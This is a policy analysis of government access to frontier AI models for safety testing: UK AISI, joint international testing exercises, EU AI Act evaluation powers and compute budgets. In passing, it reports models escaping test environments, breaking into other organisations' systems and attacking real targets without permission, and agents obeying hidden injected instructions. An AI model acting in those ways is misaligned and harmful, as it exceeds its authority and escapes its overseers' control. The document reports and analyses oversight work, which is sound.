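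The official's claim of a consistent policy is harder to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release. The two would be consistent if US agencies had already finished testing the model, but no public timetable shows whether they had.

The July incident had led AISI to pause its riskiest cyber tests, so its own security could have been another reason for caution. But the official gave a different reason, and AISI was secure enough for OpenAI to let it test GPT-6 Astra.

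On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It is not clear whether AISI tested any of them before release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that AISI would not get access to the companies' new models. That goes further than the request to wait that Politico described.

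### The October reversal and access since

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. Reuters asked Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic for comment and got no immediate reply, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph credited the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Butcher relays that the restored access also covered Google DeepMind, which Politico had not named as a target of the original request.

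The next day, Narayan confirmed on the record that AISI would go on testing the most powerful models before release. He said Britain had worked closely with the US to keep that access, and he credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

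This left the order of testing unsettled. AISI can test a model before release but after the Americans, if the Americans finish early enough. No published commitment prevents Washington from making the same request again. Washington made its September request even though an earlier technology agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the UK, had promised a closer partnership between the two countries' institutes, including staff exchanges.

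OpenAI has since given AISI early access at least once, for four days of tests on GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It is unclear whether AISI saw Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release on 9 November. AISI published an investigation of Mythos 5 on 23 October, but that model dates from June. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access to the released model through the company's recently expanded verification programmes.

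### Industry money in the Alignment Project

AISI also funds research, partly with money from companies whose models it tests. Its Alignment Project pays outside researchers to study how to keep advanced AI safe, predictable and under human control. In February 2026 OpenAI pledged about £5.6 million and Microsoft added further support, bringing the fund to more than £27 million, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). OpenAI's share is about a fifth. GovConExec reported that the government announced the first grants at the same time, to 60 projects in eight countries, and planned a second round for the summer.

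The money goes to outside projects, so it does not directly pay for AISI's tests of OpenAI's or Microsoft's models. In that respect it is less awkward than Anthropic's offer of computing power for the US government's testing. The concern is more that donors could influence which research gets done. A company with a seat on the selection panel could favour work that improves its products over work that might give a regulator grounds to delay them. Even without a seat, it might have some influence if officials hoped for a second donation.

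How much of this applies depends on who chooses the projects and whether contributors have any say, and neither is clear. It is also unclear whether Microsoft's support is cash or computing time. Computing time would tie researchers more closely to Microsoft, since they would have to run their experiments on its machines and within its limits. AISI could answer much of the concern by naming the people who choose the projects and publishing the rules on conflicts of interest.

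### The argument over a legal duty to test

On 8 July 2026, Narayan defended the voluntary system in evidence to Parliament. He noted that AISI already received recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, and said that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. Less than eight weeks later, Mythos 5.1 became the exception to this practice of pre-deployment access.

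His defence still has some force. OpenAI supplied both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra without a law requiring it, and companies have voluntarily switched off classifiers and shared private details of their safeguards. A company under a legal duty might supply only what the law listed. Testers who need something new can also get it faster through a good relationship than through a change in the law.

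By October Narayan's tone had hardened. Butcher reported that Narayan was preparing to warn that AI developers could not be left to regulate themselves, and to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendments would tighten the rules on how companies that run critical national infrastructure report AI-related security breaches, so they would not give AISI a right of access to any model.

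In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor and restrict its possible precursors, Jones reports. The bill goes well beyond testing, and private members' bills seldom pass without government support. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill the same month. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated international principles should come first.

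A testing duty could settle much of what the memoranda leave open. It could set a minimum testing period, require developers to provide a version with reduced safeguards, and give AISI a right to publish. The same terms would apply to every developer, including those that had never signed a memorandum. eWeek points out that such a law would also have to define whether AISI tests the model alone or an agent with tools, credentials and internet access. The July incident came from agents that could reach real people, so a duty limited to testing questions and answers would have missed it.

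Foreign companies are harder to regulate because Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain but has little power over one that a company keeps in the United States. If British law in August 2026 had required a test before any UK sale, the requirement would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which at first went only to American organisations. Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model, did go on general sale. A law that covered the underlying model would therefore have given AISI a claim to test it before Anthropic could sell Fable 5.1 in Britain, while a law that covered each product separately would have exempted Mythos 5.1.

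A legal duty would also help more against a request from Washington than against an order. If the White House asks a company to wait, the company can reply that it has a legal obligation in a market it wants to keep. The export controls of June 2026 were an order, and they barred every foreign national from Anthropic's two newest models. A company could not obey both such an order and a British testing law, and would probably delay or cancel its British launch. Google DeepMind might be in the same position despite its London headquarters, because the party to its memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

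Burnham has pledged to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards. An agreement between governments could settle who tests first and how long each government may take, which a British statute cannot do alone. The American president, who has argued that American AI developers should largely police themselves, would have to consent.

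## Joint tests by national institutes: who designs them and who runs the models

The governments that would have to reach such an agreement already test models together. The ten members of the international network of institutes published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Anyone could download most of the models they tested, so the institutes rarely had to ask a developer for access. They had to decide who would write the tasks, who would run the models and who would set the scoring rules. In each exercise, two or three institutes did most of this work.

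### The network since 2024

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The United States was its first chair, and Kenya was its only African member, according to Kenya News Agency. The network took its present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. American aims are more openly national. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

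Since the renaming, the members have mostly written guidance. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed a first best-practice guide for third-party evaluators. AISI expects the next guidance to focus on agents. France's institute published advice for testers who are short of time, computing power or access. It recommends identifying which decision a test will inform, then starting with a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. Adan and colleagues searched for joint exercises up to October 2026 and found none later than July 2025.

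### Three exercises

The November 2024 pilot was a proof of concept for the San Francisco meeting. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) names the American, British and Singaporean institutes as the pilot's leads. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. The American institute ran one of them in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

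Singapore, Japan and the UK led the February 2025 exercise, which covered languages and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In the language tests, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set of 699 prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran all the tests on Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit. Another model scored the answers, and people fluent in each language then checked them.

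Human scorers judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Vij and colleagues anonymised the results, so readers can't tell which model was which. Safeguards usually held slightly better in English than in other languages, except on privacy. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. Models often opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and the automated scorer frequently missed this.

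The Canadian institute's work on Cantonese shows how much the choice of prompts matters. Its reviewers judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about misuse involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the prompt was not a valid test of misuse there.

The July 2025 exercise, the network's largest, tested agents. Every member except the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also lists Japan as a lead.

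In the tests for fraud and leaks, two models used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent passed a malicious task only if it refused outright. On harmless tasks, it failed if it obeyed instructions that the testers had hidden in a file or web page, or if it gave away private details. The stronger model passed 46% of tasks on average, and the weaker one passed 23%.

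These figures reflect both safety and skill, because an agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or misusing the tools. Poor skills could also make an agent look safer than it is. Canada's reviewers found that in Farsi, agents often began a harmful task but only partly finished it because they couldn't work the tools. The reviewers expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

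Only three members, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They tested two open models on 119 hacking tasks. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, whereas in AISI's later tests Claude Mythos Preview's performance was still rising at 100 million. Signs of faults in the test environment appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

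### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan and colleagues devised a framework for analysing such arrangements, called PAAI for power, access, adequacy and independence. They divide power into design authority and infrastructure authority, and assess each separately. They distinguish two levels of design authority. An institute with framework authority sets the harms, metrics and scoring rules, while one with content authority adds tasks, data or languages within rules that others have set.

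Access covers who may use the resources, for how long, and whether testers run the models themselves or work with output from someone else's runs. A test is adequate if it is rigorous enough and suits the place it is meant to describe. Evaluators are independent if they can choose what to test, run and repeat the tests, publish the results and continue their work without approval from whoever supplies the resources.

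The researchers compiled 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise it could have joined, leaving out the United States in the third. Seven of these contain no known role, because the pilot's report names only its leads. The comparison therefore rests on 22 records, which show who did what:

| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
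| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Commented on cyber analysis | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not named | Led, ran models | Translated and annotated |
| Australia | Not named | Ran models | Ran models, added metrics |
| France | Not named | Supplied a cyber benchmark | Ran models, added tasks |
| South Korea | Not named | Translated and annotated | Ran models with varied settings |
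| EU AI Office | Not named | Joined discussions | Ran models |
| Canada | Not named | Translated and annotated | Translated and annotated |
| Kenya | Not named | Annotated | Added tasks, translated and annotated |

The lead institutes ran models in every exercise. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs. Canada is a rich country, so national income can't fully explain the difference. The EU AI Office, in the opposite role to Kenya's, ran cyber tests that others had designed.

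This account relies on public documents, which may describe the leads' work more fully than other participants' work. The documents also don't show whether an institute chose its role. Canada, for example, may have preferred to concentrate on Cantonese and Farsi.

### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues also studied twelve projects from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI for African languages, institutions or users. Two of them are Kenya's work in the February and July 2025 exercises, so the two sets of evidence overlap.

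Two projects were rated as highly independent. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, tested speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for the test's roughly 20 hours of high-end processor time. Researchers at South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets for testing how well models detect sentiment in five languages. They relied on university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers.

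Projects that relied on free credits from technology companies were rated partly independent. Uhura, a benchmark of science knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages, used OpenAI credits to test models including OpenAI's own, and several of its co-authors worked for OpenAI. AfroBench covered 64 languages with credits from Google and OpenAI. IrokoBench relied on five short-term sources of support. Lelapa AI, in South Africa, trained and tested a small language model on eight processors using credits that Microsoft provided and could withdraw.

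All four teams published independently, but there is no record that any of them had access to computing beyond its project. The companies' programmes do not renew automatically, and the companies do not disclose their rules on what researchers may publish. To check whether next year's model had the same faults, a team would have to apply again, perhaps to the company that made the model.

In two other projects, African institutions had no role in design or analysis. Hospitals in five African countries collected fetal ultrasound scans for a University of Barcelona study. The study ran on a single consumer graphics card, so a lack of computing power did not keep the hospitals out of the analysis. Georgia Tech and Google Research used published literature to test medical models on herbal remedies from ten African countries, and no author was from an African institution. The last two projects,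 a Kenyan critique of an OpenAI medical benchmark and a Rwandan review of AI in universities, did not involve running models.

Adan and colleagues found that design authority alone never gave a team more than partial independence. Because they had so few cases, they call this a documented pattern, not a statistical result. It also follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests, so a team without infrastructure was very unlikely to rate high.

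How the researchers code grants and company credits also affects the result. They treat a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. The distinction is sensible, but Sunbird's high rating depends on it, and Sunbird will also need new money when its grant ends.

### Kenya's ten fraud tasks

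In the February 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. For the July exercise, it also created ten new tasks, and the tools for them, on fraud such as phishing and impersonation. Some tasks referred to M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile-money service, and its operator, Safaricom. The exercise also tested agents in other languages on these tasks, and the Hindi version replaced those names with Airtel Money and Airtel.

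Four institutes that were not leads contributed substantially to the design of the July exercise, and Kenya was the only one of the four that did not run models. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, wrote the annotation guide and led the analysis. Kenya's staff labeled the Kiswahili results by hand, and the published pass rates are based on those labels.

The stronger agent passed 51% of the Kiswahili tasks and the weaker one 20%. The weaker agent failed all 29 tasks in which a user openly asked it to misuse sensitive information. Even the stronger one shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them.

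The automated scoring was less dependable. Two models acted as scorers, and their rate of disagreement with human reviewers varied by language, from 15% to 36% for one and from 23% to 41% for the other. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most types of task. The developer of the less accurate scorer lists English as the only language the model supports. Both scorers were usually too lenient, so a tester who used them to reduce human review could miss real failures.

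Adan and colleagues observe that the people best placed to notice these errors had the least control over the scoring tools, but they do not claim that this caused the errors. The evidence for a link is weak. Singapore's own institute handled Hindi. In the February exercise, the automated scorer did worst in Japanese, with 18.9% disagreement, even though Japan was a co-lead and ran its own tests. Disagreement in Kiswahili was at most 5%. The scoring model's ability in a particular language and type of task probably matters more than which institute is in charge.

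### Why one institute runs the tests

Central control has practical advantages. If each institute tested its own language with slightly different settings, the effects of those settings could be mistaken for differences between languages. The agent exercise also required about 1,000 translated tools. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the agent could fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Such mistakes are easier to trace when one institute is in charge of the tests. The members still divided the annotation and much of the analysis among themselves.

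In the cyber tests, three institutes shared the work of running the models. They first ran the same baseline tests to make sure their set-ups matched, then each varied different settings. Independent runs can also improve the method. When France tried the fraud and leak tasks on another model, it noticed that the instructions asked the automated scorer to identify the type of task it was judging, which the testers already knew, so it wrote a version without that step. Korea ran its own tests and found that larger models usually passed more often.

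Kenya could in principle repeat the February tests without anyone's permission, because the models and prompts can be downloaded. It would need processors, perhaps through a public computing grant. Adan and colleagues note that Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented dedicated computing power. Repeating the July tests in full would be harder because the stronger agent was a closed model.

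Adan and colleagues argue that more resources on the same terms would not be enough. They propose that every participant in a joint exercise should get computing power and model access directly, under written multi-year terms. Each should also lead the work on at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including its metrics and scoring. The organisers should check automated scorers in every language, and participants should be free to publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped build. Outside the exercises, the researchers want companies to offer renewable multi-year access, and governments and international bodies to fund permanent institutions as well as projects.

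Some of these changes would cost little, because the leads could grant rights to publish and reuse material at almost no expense, and the human labels needed to check a scorer already exist. Computing power for all ten institutes would cost far more, and would mainly help those that want to keep testing after an exercise ends. Giving each participant its own category would probably have the most effect on which risks the network tests. With its own category, Kenya could have decided how many tasks to devote to mobile-money fraud and what counted as a pass, instead of adding ten tasks to a set of 156.

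## The European Union: access rights written into law

The EU's AI Office helped run the network's cybersecurity tests in July 2025, on models that anyone could download. Since 2 August 2026 it has had a legal right to examine models that companies keep on their own servers. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can fine developers that refuse. The only reported uses of these powers so far are requests for information. The EU got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September through negotiation, and that access went to a different agency.

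### When the AI Office can evaluate a model

The right comes from Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The article covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which companies build into products such as chatbots and agents.

The AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it requested under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate the most advanced models to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, harmful manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. This range is much wider than that of the American preview scheme, which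 focuses on hacking.

An investigation of systemic risk may follow an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* notes that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 on incidents in which models had escaped control.

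Before any evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards. Its request for access must then state the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and fines for not complying. These steps make Article 92 a poor tool for routine checks. The AI Office needs a legal reason to request access, whereas AISI can ask for a model simply because it is new and powerful.

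### Access equal to that of the developer's staff

The Commission set out the practical details in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026. The Commission can ask to use a model through a programming interface, as customers do. It can also ask for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while it runs. The regulation allows access at every level that the developer's own employees have, and does not limit access to those levels.

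The regulation's article on access does not mention model versions with reduced safeguards. But if a developer's own researchers use a helpful-only version, the Commission could presumably demand access to it too. The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation, and a model's trained refusals arguably count as such a constraint.

The Commission can set a minimum speed and volume of requests, so a developer could not comply by offering a connection too slow for a serious test. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would track the evaluators' work, because a developer that hosts the model could otherwise read the test questions and train its next model to pass them. The article does not specify who pays for the computing.

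Google DeepMind's memorandum with the British government, which promises AISI "priority technical access", specifies none of these things.

### Outside experts, fines and confidentiality

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the past 12 months.

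Such a contract does not automatically disqualify anyone. A stricter rule would protect independence, but it could exclude many of the people who know the work best, because private testers such as Apollo Research have gained much of their experience by working with developers. A developer can send the Commission written objections to an expert but has no veto.

A developer that fails to provide access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, so a fine would probably come too late to affect a launch.

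In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees a risk of serious damage and has preliminary grounds to think that a developer has broken the Act. Section 3 of the American order, by contrast, explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance.

The Act also limits what evaluators may disclose. Article 78 requires everyone who helps apply the law to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities must also secure the data they collect and delete it once they no longer need it (Springlex, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). This reduces the risk of leaks, though early deletion could make it harder to compare one year's model with the next.

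The confidentiality rules still allow authorities to issue warnings. Under Article 78, the Commission can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement with it. AISI might not qualify because it is a research organisation, not a regulator.

Article 92 does not require evaluation findings to be published. The public might hear of a serious problem through a warning or a fine, but might never hear about an evaluation that found nothing wrong. A bank or hospital choosing a model might therefore learn less from a compulsory European test than from a voluntary British one.

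### The first requests for information

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

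Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had asked AI developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the companies.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of enforcement, because the office cannot judge compliance without knowing what a model can do and how its developer trained it. If the developer's answers are inadequate, the office can also evaluate the model under Article 92.

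In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the AI Office's requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating both companies over the incidents that summer, when their models broke into other organisations' systems. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. In speeches that month, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

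If the formal answers are also insufficient, the AI Office will have met the condition for a compliance evaluation. Its case may still be weak, because the models escaped during tests, and lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers companies' testing. The office could reply that the Act requires companies with the most powerful models to assess and limit those models' risks, and that this duty includes secure testing. The dispute also matters for pre-deployment testing in general. If a model counts as research until its release, the AI Office may have no right to examine it while the developer can still easily change it.

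### External evaluation under the Code of Practice

The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes how developers can meet their duties under the Act, including through independent external evaluation. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

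A company that does not sign a code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Council of the EU (2026), however, notes in its text of the 2026 amendments that such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies.

The Code asks signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code does not explain what this means in practice. Appropriate access may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", which the researchers match to three access levels of their own, from black-box to white-box.

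If current practice defines the first standard, Charnock and colleagues think a company could meet it with black-box access and minimal information. They think this might suit a minor update or a model with low systemic risk, but would expect more for a big jump in ability. The Code leaves open how much is needed in each case.

Testers who know about a model's training data, its safeguards and the company's own test results can look for what the company missed. Charnock and colleagues found that some evaluators get no testing time before release, others get less than a week, and a few get more than 20 working days.

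The AI Office has also been consulting specialists on how qualified and independent these evaluators need to be, according to a European Commission call for workshop participants. The answer will affect how much weight their results deserve. The developer arranges outside testing of its model under the Code, while the Commission chooses the evaluators under Article 92. The Code's advantage is that a developer can bring in evaluators before release, without a regulator first needing legal grounds.

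### Five months of negotiation over Mythos

The EU negotiated for five months in 2026 to get access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The negotiations would therefore have begun around April, when AISI was publishing its results on Claude Mythos Preview.

For most of that time, the EU had no right to insist on access. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic still offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos before the new powers took effect. Virkkunen pointed out that access to models would become mandatory from August where necessary.

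The American export controls of June then set back the talks, because at first only certain American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, as Euronews reported in *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026).

On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. In The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), he credits "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and does not mention Article 92. Anthropic had released the model to selected partners three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). AISI had tested it in July. By 10 September, Anthropic had released its successor, Mythos 5.1, to American organisations.

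It is hard to tell how much the law helped. The AI Office had held its new powers for less than six weeks when ENISA got access, and the prospect of a compulsory request may have made Anthropic more willing to agree. But ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only a week before. Both companies faced the same European law, so the law alone cannot explain why Anthropic took so much longer. The US government's influence over who received Mythos 5 probably explains part of the difference.

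The AI Office might have had a good legal claim to Mythos 5 from August. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners, but Anthropic sold the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5. The AI Office would find it much harder to reach a model that a company kept entirely within the United States.

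### Strong on depth, weak on timing

The law gives the EU a stronger claim to deep access than to early access. Once the AI Office has a legal ground, it can demand a model's weights and employee-level tools, which no published British memorandum promises. A developer cannot withdraw access because it disliked the last report. The AI Office has the same right over companies, such as Meta, that have stayed out of some voluntary schemes.

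The right, like a British testing duty, would help more if the US government asked a developer to withhold a model than if it ordered the developer to do so. A developer that had only been asked would have to weigh the request against a large European fine.

Early access is harder to get because Article 92 doesn't require developers to submit models before release. The Commission can keep a model off the market, which suggests that it expects to intervene before release in some urgent cases, but it first needs signs that the developer has broken the Act. If a new model's abilities are unknown, there may be no such signs until somebody has tested it.

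The AI Office also has few people for the job. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The 2026 amendments promise the office "adequate resources", also subject to the budget.

Under the same amendments, the office is now solely responsible for supervising most AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Staff who do this work have less time to test models for dangerous abilities. The office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, partly to support model testing. Outside experts could add skills quickly, but the office would still need its own people to choose them, define the tests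 and turn the findings into a legal case.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for firm enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" has occurred. So far, incidents have strongly influenced what the office focuses on, as they have at AISI. The office has a small staff and could easily spend its first year on last summer's break-ins before it gets to less visible risks.

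Politics may also discourage the Commission from enforcing the law strongly. When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A fine for refusing access to a model could provoke a similar response. If developers expect the Commission to avoid such a dispute, the threat of a fine will give them less reason to cooperate.

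### Sandboxes and test sites for companies

The AI Act also covers companies' access to public facilities. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests an AI product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, following a plan agreed between them. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) notes that taking part is voluntary and that the sandboxes aim partly to help products reach the market sooner.

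Article 58 of the AI Act requires the Commission to write detailed rules for regulatory sandboxes. Under these rules, sandboxes must be open to any company that meets fair and transparent criteria, and applicants must get an answer within three months. Only small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, are guaranteed free access, and regulators may still charge them for exceptional costs.

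The 2026 amendments also allow the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox, which would have to prioritise small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger "small mid-caps". This may help few of them, because the sandbox is only for products that the AI Office supervises. A start-up that builds an app on somebody else's model would usually need a national sandbox.

At the last published count, in August 2025, only Spain had a sandbox running. Five countries were setting one up, four had declared an intention to do so and sixteen had communicated no plans, according to parliamentary figures in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive areas such as biometrics and justice. Every member state originally had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but the amendments moved the deadline to 2 August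 2027.

That leaves little time before 2 December 2027, when the main rules for high-risk systems in those areas start to apply. If a country opened its sandbox on the last permitted day, a company that applied at once might not get an answer until early November, which would leave it a month to test its product.

Companies have good reasons to apply. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, a company that follows the sandbox plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith will not be fined for breaching the Act, though it remains liable for harm to others. At the end, it gets an exit report that can speed up its product's approval. The report becomes public only if the company and the regulator both agree, and even the Commission needs the company's consent to read it. National authorities must publish annual reports, or extracts from them, on incidents and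 lessons learned, but buyers may never find out which product had problems.

Article 58 also requires regulators to direct participants, where relevant, to Testing and Experimentation Facilities, sites where companies can try out AI products. The article's guarantee of free access covers the sandbox but not these facilities. A start-up could therefore receive free supervision but have to pay for the technical tests it needs.

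Sandboxes are best suited to risks from one product in one setting, such as a system for sorting job applications that treats women and men differently. Under the law, regulators must look especially for risks to fundamental rights, health and safety, but they get no access through a national sandbox to the weights of a model that a participant has licensed from another company. A sandbox trial would therefore be unlikely to reveal that the underlying model can break into a hardened network, or that it sometimes attacks real targets without permission. It could also miss harm that appears only after thousands of companies have put the same model into their products. Participation is also voluntary, so a company that expects bad results can stay away.

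## Public computing and open test platforms

A company in a European sandbox gets a regulator's supervision, but it still has to find processors and test data. The United States and Britain provide computing power to researchers through national programmes, and in July 2026 NIST opened a platform that grades models on private data. Access to these programmes and the platform is easier to get than early access to an unreleased model, but they are much less useful for testing dangerous abilities, partly because such tests now need so much computing power.

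### What a small budget hides

Limiting the number of tokens a model may use in a test restricts how much capability it can show. AISI's July 2026 briefing *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting a curve of success rate against tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the final score is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

The number of tokens a model can use has a large effect on its measured hacking ability. AISI measures this ability by time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's smaller cyber tasks, the strongest models had a time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. A rule that set the danger threshold at 8 hours would classify these models as dangerous only in the test with the larger token budget.

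Low token caps affect results on long tasks most. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. No model finished the 32-step range that AISI used for Claude Mythos Preview until it had at least 30 million tokens. Newer models also make better use of a large budget, so a low cap hides how much models are improving as well as what they can do. Over the past year, AISI's trend line for the best models was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

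Extra computing doesn't improve results on every kind of test. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A tester with little money can probably still study medical advice well, but will struggle to measure how well models can hack.

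Low budgets also make failures hard to interpret. A model that breaks into a network on a low budget has shown that it can do so, but a model that fails may be weak or may just have needed a larger budget. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

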